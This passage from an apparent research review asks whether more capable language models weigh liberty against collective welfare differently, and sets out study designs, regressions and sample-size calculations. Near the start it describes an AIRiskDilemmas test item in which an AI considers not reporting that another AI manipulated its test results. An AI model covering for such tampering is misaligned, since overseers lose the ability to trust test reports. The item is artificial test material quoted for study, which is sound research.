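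### Value ratings from AIRiskDilemmas

The other comparison rates values such as freedom and care directly. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced AIRiskDilemmas, in which an AI system has to choose between two actions. In one dilemma, it discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but reporting this would stop medical trials that are helping dying patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and labelled each action with the values that support it. The values fall into 16 classes. The researchers tested models on 3,000 dilemmas.

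Each choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action over the values behind the rejected one. The researchers used these wins to calculate an Elo rating for each value, much as Arena does for models. If a model's rating for freedom were 1,040 and its rating for care 980 (both invented), the usual Elo formula would predict that freedom wins 59% of their contests. But most actions are labeled with several values. If actions that support freedom often also involve telling the truth, a model that always picked the truthful action would get a high rating for freedom too.

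Privacy ranked first or second for all the leading models from different developers, but their rankings of care and freedom differed substantially. Care was among the top three values for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, but tenth for GPT-4.1 and eleventh for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These value classes don't match liberty and collective welfare exactly. "Freedom" includes collective as well as individual liberty, and "care" can mean care for one person. "Cooperation", which covers unity and mutual benefit, is closer to collective welfare.

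Chiu and colleagues correlated the ratings for 28 models with the models' scores on HarmBench, which tests whether models resist harmful requests, such as requests for help with cybercrime. A higher score indicates a safer model.

| Value | Rank correlation with HarmBench | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.48 | Yes |
| Freedom | 0.36 | No |
| Cooperation | −0.32 | No |

Models that put more weight on care were less safe on HarmBench. This doesn't show how care relates to capability, even if safer models also tend to be more capable. For example, if safety on HarmBench had a correlation of 0.5 with capability, the correlation between care and capability could be anywhere from −1.00 to 0.52.

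The study used Arena ratings to measure capability in only one analysis, which examined consistency. For ten models, the researchers compared each model's ranking of values when its actions affected people with its ranking when they affected other AI systems. The two rankings were more alike in models with higher Arena ratings (correlation 0.85). This supports the coherence claim, that more capable models have more consistent preferences, but doesn't show whether they favour freedom more or less. Random answers from weaker models could also produce this correlation.

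Comparisons by model size and reasoning effort come closer to testing whether capability changes values. Models of different sizes in the same family mostly had similar priorities, including Llama 3.1 8B and the 405B version. More reasoning made little difference to the priorities of o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or DeepSeek R1. These results are evidence against values shifting with capability, though Chiu and colleagues judged similarity from the rankings and didn't calculate a correlation. There were exceptions in the Llama 4, Gemma 3 and Ministral families, where models in the same family differed greatly on values including care and freedom. The researchers suggest that different training may be the reason, but they didn't test this.

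### From an AI's own choices to its advice

The ratings come from forced choices in which the first option was always to do something and the second was not to do it. A model that often chose the first option because of its position would get higher ratings for values that tend to support acting. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) later used the same dilemmas and shuffled the options to correct for this.

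Asking models directly which of two values matters more produced very different rankings from the dilemmas. The two rankings correlated at −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly and first in their choices. Chiu and colleagues argue that choices are the better guide to behaviour. However, the nurse's case concerns the advice a model gives, and these dilemmas are about what an AI system should do itself.

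*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) sorted the alternatives that people and six models proposed for moral dilemmas into 16 value classes and compared the results for advisor and agent dilemmas. The table gives the percentage of alternatives in two of the classes.

| Source of the alternatives | Freedom, advisor | Freedom, agent | Cooperation, advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
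| People | 6.0% | 9.0% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5 | 2.7% | 5.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude 4.5 | 5.3% | 14.6% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 11.8% | 8.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 4.7% | 7.3% | 10.7% |
| Mistral 123B | 3.3% | 6.2% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.3% |

Freedom was less common in the advisor dilemmas for every model, but the models ranked in almost the same order in both roles. This gives some hope that differences between models in agent dilemmas, like those in AIRiskDilemmas, carry over to advice.

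Freedom had no clear relation to capability here, since GPT-5 ranked second lowest on it and the much weaker Llama 3.3 70B ranked lowest. Cooperation was most common for Llama and Mistral, probably the two weakest models. If that pattern held in a larger sample, more capable models would put less weight on cooperation without putting more on freedom. But six models are too few to establish this, and the percentages for freedom in the advisor dilemmas are so low that a few answers could change the order.

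## What evidence would settle the question

No published study can decide between the three views, because none has measured both capability and how models weigh liberty against collective welfare in enough independent models. A large survey of models would establish only a correlation, so to find the cause, researchers would also have to vary capability and training separately. They have run small versions of most of these experiments on stereotypes, political opinions and moral verdicts, but apparently not on personal advice.

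### Requests that separate liberty from other habits

A model may tell the nurse to go because its advice favours her freedom, because it usually recommends change, or because it usually agrees with the person asking. Four versions of her dilemma can separate these explanations. In two, she wants the job abroad but her parents need her at home. In the other two, she wants to stay but the family needs the foreign salary to pay off a debt. In one version of each pair, she asks what to do, and in the other, her brother, who wants whatever the family needs, asks whether to pressure her. The table shows which side three simple kinds of model would take.

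| Version | Always says "go" | Always agrees with the person asking | Always favours liberty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse asks, wants to go | Liberty | Liberty | Liberty |
| Nurse asks, wants to stay | Welfare | Liberty | Liberty |
| Brother asks, she wants to go | Liberty | Welfare | Liberty |
| Brother asks, she wants to stay | Welfare | Welfare | Liberty |
| Share of answers for liberty | 50% | 50% | 100% |

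Only the last model scores above 50%. Real models will mix these habits, and the differences between versions show how strong each one is.

The dilemmas should cover several domains, such as care for relatives, marriage, work, health and neighbourhood rules. Each domain should have its own score, because a single total could hide a relation between capability and the values in the advice.

Writing many dilemmas matters more than repeating a few. Let M be the variance between models in their overall leaning, X the variance that arises because particular dilemmas push particular models one way, and E the variance between one model's answers to the same dilemma. With D dilemmas and k answers to each,

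reliability = M / (M + X/D + E/(D × k))

Suppose the corresponding standard deviations are 5, 25 and 35 percentage points. The table shows what 400 answers per model would achieve.

| Dilemmas | Answers to each | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.73 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.84 |

In Jeripity Venkata's audit, each model gave 280 answers to just ten dilemmas. On these invented figures, its reliability would be 0.27.

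The wording of the prompts should vary as well. Debevc and colleagues chose their 300 combinations of settings with a Latin hypercube, a sampling plan that covers the options for each setting evenly. This let them estimate how much each setting mattered without running every combination, and separate the effect of wording from the uncertainty in a model's answer to a fixed prompt.

The study has to include refusals and neutral answers in its results. If 30% of one model's answers favour liberty, 10% favour welfare and 60% favour neither, and another model's shares are 60%, 20% and 20%, then for both models 75% of the answers that take a side favour liberty. But the second model takes a side twice as often. The study should therefore report all the shares and use the share for liberty minus the share for welfare as its main score, which is 20 points for the first model and 40 for the second.

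People from several countries should score a sample of the answers, and models from several developers should score all of them. These judges need to see the dilemma but not the name of the model that answered. Researchers should check that each judge uses the whole scale. One of the audit's two judges, Llama 3.3 70B, gave such similar marks for autonomy, authority and family that Jeripity Venkata left them out of the analysis.

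Finally, a stronger model may give different advice because it predicts the consequences better. To test this, researchers can ask each model separately how likely it is that paid carers could cope, or that the nurse could get her old job back. They can also specify these outcomes in the dilemma and check whether the models still give different advice. If the advice no longer differs, the models disagreed in their predictions rather than in how they weighed freedom against family.

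### A capability score without moral content

The capability score shouldn't depend on values. This rules out Arena ratings. It also affects MMLU, one of the twelve benchmarks in Ren and colleagues' capability score, because two of MMLU's 57 subjects are "moral disputes" and "moral scenarios". Researchers could drop those two subjects and keep the rest.

The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* can then combine the tests. It assumes that

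score of model m on benchmark b = σ(αᵦ × (Cₘ − Dᵦ))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates models, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fixed α at 1 and D at 0 for WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about language. They estimated C at 2.65 for GPT-5 and 1.40 for Claude 2.0, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 93% and 80%. They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

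The choice of benchmarks can favour one developer's models. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding test and worse on a test with images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A score based mostly on coding would therefore rank Claude models higher, and any values typical of Claude would seem linked to capability. Researchers can check for this by recomputing the score with one type of test left out at a time. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) similarly fits separate scales to knowledge tests and to tests of models working as agents.

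Published scores may also come from a different version of a model than the one that gives the advice. *Frontier Lag* (2026) says that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses each model's best result on a benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort. A study that asked for advice at low effort would then pair one version's advice with another version's score. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of a French site where users compare models, could match only 10 to 38 model versions with each capability benchmark. It warns that even versions with the same name can have different instructions and computing budgets. The safest course is to rerun the benchmarks on the same models, with the same settings used for the advice.

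When the strongest models all score near the top of a test, researchers can still try to compare how the models reached their answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) estimates a new model's capability from records of its behaviour, using reference models of known capability. That method would be risky for a study of values in advice, because a judge that reads whole answers might respond to their tone or priorities, which such a study has to keep out of the capability score.

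A second predictor, for models whose developers publish the details, is the amount of computation used in training. Ren and colleagues estimated it as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where tokens are the word fragments a model reads. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would use 7.2 × 10²³ operations. This estimate doesn't depend on the choice of test questions. But size and capability are hard to separate, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that the usual capability scores are mostly a proxy for a model's parameter count. Comparing models of similar size but different scores would help show whether size or scores, if either, correlate with the values in the advice.

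### A regression with developer, family, date and post-training

A regression estimates how much the advice differs between models of different capability when the other measured factors are the same. For each model,

L = a + b × C + D + F + t × T + P + e

- L is the main score for advice, which is higher when the model favours liberty more.
- a is a constant that sets the starting level.
- C is capability in standard deviations, and b is the change in L for each standard deviation. The study is mainly about b.
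- D is a separate adjustment for each developer, for example because a company tells its labellers to respect users' choices.
- F is an adjustment for each model family. One developer can have several families with different data, so D alone isn't enough.
- T is the release date in years, and t is the yearly trend that all developers share.
- P is an adjustment for the type of post-training, such as example answers only, preference optimisation or extra training in reasoning.
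- e is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

If b is 4, a model one standard deviation more capable than another scores 4 points higher when everything else in the formula is equal.

Developers often don't say which models share data, but researchers can infer some of these links. *PhyloLM* (2024) borrows a method from genetics. It gives models the same opening text, treats the words they produce next like variants of a gene, and uses them to reconstruct known model families. For this study, the opening texts should have nothing to do with values. Otherwise, two unrelated models that give similar advice could be grouped in the same family, and F would absorb the difference the study is trying to explain.

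Other researchers already account for models' shared origins. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* treats the base model as a confounder when relating six benchmarks across more than 1,500 models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) compares about 100 public models and finds that model families differ in how efficiently they turn computing power into capability. Neither paper examines values, but a values study could use the same adjustments.

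Post-training is the hardest factor to account for. Liu and colleagues found that the order of training methods matters even when the mix of opinions stays the same. Models exaggerated the majority opinion less when preference optimisation came before reinforcement learning than when it came after. Outsiders rarely know which methods a commercial model's developer used, let alone in what order. For open models, researchers can measure the training data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared stances in training documents with stances in models' answers and found an average correlation of 0.88. That fits the view that training data determines a model's values, but the correlation is across policy issues within each model, so it doesn't show that data explains the differences between models.

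Adjusting for post-training can also remove part of the effect of capability. If a developer makes a model more capable by training it to reason, and the reasoning changes its advice, then adjusting for P takes part of that effect out of b. The study should report b with and without P.

Overlap between the terms makes the estimate of b less precise. If the other terms predict half of the variation in C, as release date alone did in Zhu's data, the study needs about twice as many models to estimate b as precisely as it would with no overlap. If they predict 80%, it needs five times as many.

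### Differences between families and within them

A single b can mix two very different relations. Suppose three companies each release a weaker and a stronger model.

| Family | Capability of the two models | Advice favouring liberty |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 and 110 | 50% and 50% |
| B | 120 and 130 | 60% and 60% |
| C | 140 and 150 | 70% and 70% |

Across the six models, the correlation between capability and advice is 0.96. Yet in every family, the stronger model gives the same advice as the weaker one. To separate the two relations, researchers can replace b × C with

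b₁ × (family's average C) + b₂ × (model's C − family's average C)

Here b₁ is 0.5 points per point of capability and b₂ is 0. That result would fit the view that developers set the values. If values change with capability, b₂ should differ from zero in the same direction in most families.

The best comparison within a model family uses models of different sizes that were released together with the same post-training, because successive releases differ in more than capability. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters after prompting them to adopt particular moral values. The prompts shifted all four models' political answers in broadly the same directions, but shifted the larger models' answers further. This suggests that size affected how well the models played a role more than which way their answers shifted, though the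 study didn't test advice.

### How many models the study would need

Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real correlation at the 5% significance level. The number of independent models this takes is about

N = (2.80 / z)² + 3, where z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For r = 0.5, z is 0.549 and N is about 29. For r = 0.3, N is about 85.

Noise in the scores increases the sample size needed. If the advice score has a reliability of 0.7 and the capability score 0.9, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as about 0.5 × √(0.7 × 0.9) = 0.40. StatsDirect's *Sample Size for Pearson's Correlation* gives a sample size of 47 for detecting a correlation of 0.4, so moderate noise requires a sample more than 50% larger than detecting 0.5 would.

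Related models reduce the amount of information further. If each family has m models, a sample is worth roughly its total number of models divided by

1 + (m − 1) × (within-family correlation of capability) × (within-family correlation of values)

A within-family correlation of 0.7 means 70% of the variation lies between families. For 60 models in ten families of six, with both correlations at 0.7, the divisor is 1 + 5 × 0.49 = 3.45, so they are equivalent to about 17 independent models. Sixty models in 30 families of two would be equivalent to about 40. The table shows how many models a study would need with these within-family correlations.

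| Correlation as measured | Independent models | Models in families of two | Models in families of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29 | 43 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 47 | 70 | 162 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 127 | 293 |

Running that many models is feasible. *The One-Word Census* (2026) put 96 prompts to 105 models eight times each, for more than 80,000 answers. Finding enough unrelated models is harder, since there may not be 85 developers that train competitive models from scratch. Variants of one model add less than the same number of unrelated models would. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) calculated that a developer who picks the best result from 27 related variants gains about the same advantage as one who picks from between 5 and 19 independent variants, depending on how similar the related ones are.

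*A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2015) explains how to calculate margins of error when errors are correlated within groups. These methods can still understate the uncertainty with only about ten groups, so the number of model families matters more than the number of models.

A small sample is just as big a problem when the study finds no correlation. With the equivalent of 17 independent models, a measured correlation of zero would have a 95% interval from about −0.48 to 0.48, which doesn't rule out a substantial relation. With 85, the interval would be about −0.21 to 0.21.

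Comparisons within families are less affected by this problem, because each model has close relatives to serve as a baseline, but they need more accurate measurements. If 70% of the variation in advice scores lies between families and 30% is noise, none of the variation within families is real. If both measures had a reliability of 0.9, two thirds of the within-family variation in each would be real, and a true within-family correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.33.

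Researchers can correct b for noise in the capability score. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI prices, replaces each model's estimated capability with its expected true value, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. In the simplest case,

expected value = μ + τ² / (τ² + s²) × (estimate − μ)

where μ is the average, τ the real standard deviation between models and s the standard error of the estimate. If μ is 130, τ is 10 and s is 3, an estimate of 150 becomes 148.3. The correction removes a bias towards zero in b, but it can't restore the information that the noise destroyed.

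### One base model with different post-training

To test directly whether training sets values, researchers could train copies of one base model on different sets of answers. One set would mostly favour liberty and another would mostly favour family or community, with equally good facts and reasoning in both. The researchers would then compare the copies' benchmark scores and their advice in domains that the training left out.

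Liu et al. and Bhatia et al. have run versions of this experiment with political opinions. A test on advice needs two further controls. The first is a copy of the model trained on answers that have nothing to do with values. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* reports that fine-tuning often shifted models' political scores regardless of what the data contained. For its Gemma model, 75% of the neutral tasks caused a significant shift, the same share as the politically relevant tasks.

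The other control is to repeat the training with different random seeds, which set a model's starting weights and the order in which it reads the data. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ten small models that differed only in their seeds. The models' overall stereotype scores were close, with standard deviations of 0.84 and 1.21 percentage points on two tests, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44 points. If advice on one kind of dilemma is as unstable, a researcher who trained each copy only once could mistake random variation for an effect of the data.

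### One recipe on base models of different strength

The opposite experiment holds post-training fixed and varies the base model. Bhatia and colleagues came close by training four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on the same data. Each dataset had similar effects on the Llama and Qwen models' opinions. But the models differed little in strength, and the researchers didn't set out to relate strength to opinions.

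Testing models trained on a single mix wouldn't settle the question, because a stronger model may just learn that mix more accurately. The invented figures below show the share of advice favouring liberty after training on each of three mixes.

| Training answers that favour liberty | Weak model | Strong model, if it only learns the data better | Strong model, if capability favours liberty |
|---|---|---|---|
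| 30% | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 70% | 60% | 70% | 70% |

The experiment needs at least two mixes because both explanations predict the same result with the 70% mix but opposite changes with the 30% mix.

The base models should also share their pre-training data. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that base models from several families already distinguish moral themes such as authority and loyalty internally, and that post-training reshapes these patterns but doesn't create them. If a strong and a weak base model come from different companies, any difference in their advice could come from differences in that data.

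### Checkpoints from one training run

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points during training. Researchers can compare them to see how values change as one model becomes more capable. Yahia and colleagues examined more than 780 checkpoints, mostly from two open model series, OLMo 2 and Pythia. They compared the probabilities that the checkpoints assigned to stereotyped sentences, such as one calling people in Italy lazy, and to otherwise identical sentences that reverse the stereotype.

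In the smallest OLMo 2 model, bias rose most sharply during the first 7% or so of pre-training, while the model was acquiring basic language skills. It then stayed roughly level through the rest of training, including post-training. Changing the pre-training data had modest effects on the overall score. In one set of five mixtures, the share of stereotyped preferences stayed between 61.0% and 63.5%. If leanings on liberty behave like this, they could correlate strongly with capability among very weak models and not at all among the models people use for advice. But stereotypes may be a poor guide to those leanings, since Bhatia and colleagues found that opinions changed a lot during post-training.

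Early checkpoints can't give advice. Yahia and colleagues had to leave out a test that required written answers because many early checkpoints failed to produce valid ones. Researchers could get around this by giving every checkpoint the same short training in answering questions, using examples balanced between liberty and welfare. Later checkpoints would still have been trained on more text as well as being more capable, so this design can't fully separate the effect of data from that of capability. It does hold the developer and most of the training choices fixed.

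### One model at different levels of reasoning effort

Reasoning effort is the easiest thing to vary because the model's parameters stay the same. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios with reasoning on and off, and asked for a yes-or-no verdict and the ethical theory behind it.

| Model | Average reasoning tokens when on | Verdicts that changed | Ethical theory that changed |
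|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

The verdicts changed little, which is some evidence that reasoning doesn't have a large effect on values. Part of the change is probably noise, because verdicts also differed between repeats of the same request in up to 7 scenarios per model and mode. Claude hardly reasoned, so its result is weak evidence of what more reasoning would do.

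Madur also reports that reasoning brought the models closer together on the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed without it. The average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. But scenarios picked for their disagreement will tend to show more agreement the second time, even if reasoning has no effect. Agreement across all 100 scenarios was almost the same with and without reasoning.

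A better test would use open models, whose settings researchers control. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) did this with two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, changing only the effort level between low, medium and high, but it studied the cost of reasoning, not values. With commercial models, changing one setting can mean changing another. In *HireWatch* (2026), a study of compliance with employment law, turning on reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4.6 also meant raising its temperature, which controls randomness, from 0 to 1, so the effects of the two changes couldn't be separated.

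The study should also record how much each model reasoned and whether its benchmark scores rose. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that several models set to low effort usually did no reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5, with a budget of about 8,000 tokens, typically used 639. If the benchmark scores didn't rise, the experiment hasn't changed capability.

Longer answers might also change advice for reasons unrelated to moral reasoning. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) controlled for this by having models either think about what was at stake or restate the situation in detail, with the same limit of 512 tokens. Thinking about the stakes moved their choices further towards their own moral judgements than restating the situation did. But Llama 3.1 8B finished its reasoning in 90% of cases and OLMo 3 in only 8%, so a future test should set a limit high enough for every model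 to finish.

### What each view predicts

The sceptical view is that weaker models only look different because they pick options at random more often. Testing this requires a separate experiment in which the same models answer the same dilemmas both as forced choices and in free text. If the view is right, the relation between benchmark scores and values should mostly disappear in the free text, and in the forced choices after correcting for random answers.

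Before collecting any data, researchers should decide on the smallest effect that would matter, such as a 5-point change in the advice score for each standard deviation of capability. Otherwise, people who hold a view could dismiss a small effect or a vague null result. Each view can also be partly right. For example, a developer's data might set the general leaning of the advice, while capability changes it slightly and the test exaggerates the change. The table lists the predictions of each view in its pure form.

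| Design | Values change with capability | Data and developers set values | The relation comes from the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, between families | Stronger families lean further one way | Any relation mostly disappears after adjusting for developer, family and post-training | A relation appears mainly in forced choices |
| Models within one family | Advice shifts the same way with capability in most families | Little shift if data and post-training stay the same | No shift in free text after correcting for noise |
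| Forced choice against free text | The relation appears in both | Differences between developers appear in both | The relation is much weaker in free text |
| One base model, different post-training | Copies with equal scores give similar advice | Advice follows the training answers while scores stay similar | Differences shrink when the answer format changes |
| One recipe, stronger and weaker base models | Advice shifts the same way with every training mix | Advice follows the mix, whatever the model's strength | Stronger models answer more consistently but lean the same way |
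| Checkpoints from one run | Advice keeps shifting as scores rise | Advice shifts when the training data changes | Shifts stop once the model can answer reliably |
| One model, different reasoning effort | Advice shifts as effort raises scores | Little change in the average leaning | Less random variation, with the same average in free text |
| **Result that would count against the view** | No shift of 5 points or more within families or in the last three experiments, with intervals narrow enough to exclude one | Opposite training sets produce the same advice, or capability shifts advice by 5 points or more with the data held fixed | A shift of 5 points or more remains in free text after correcting for noise, agreement with the user and habitual answers |
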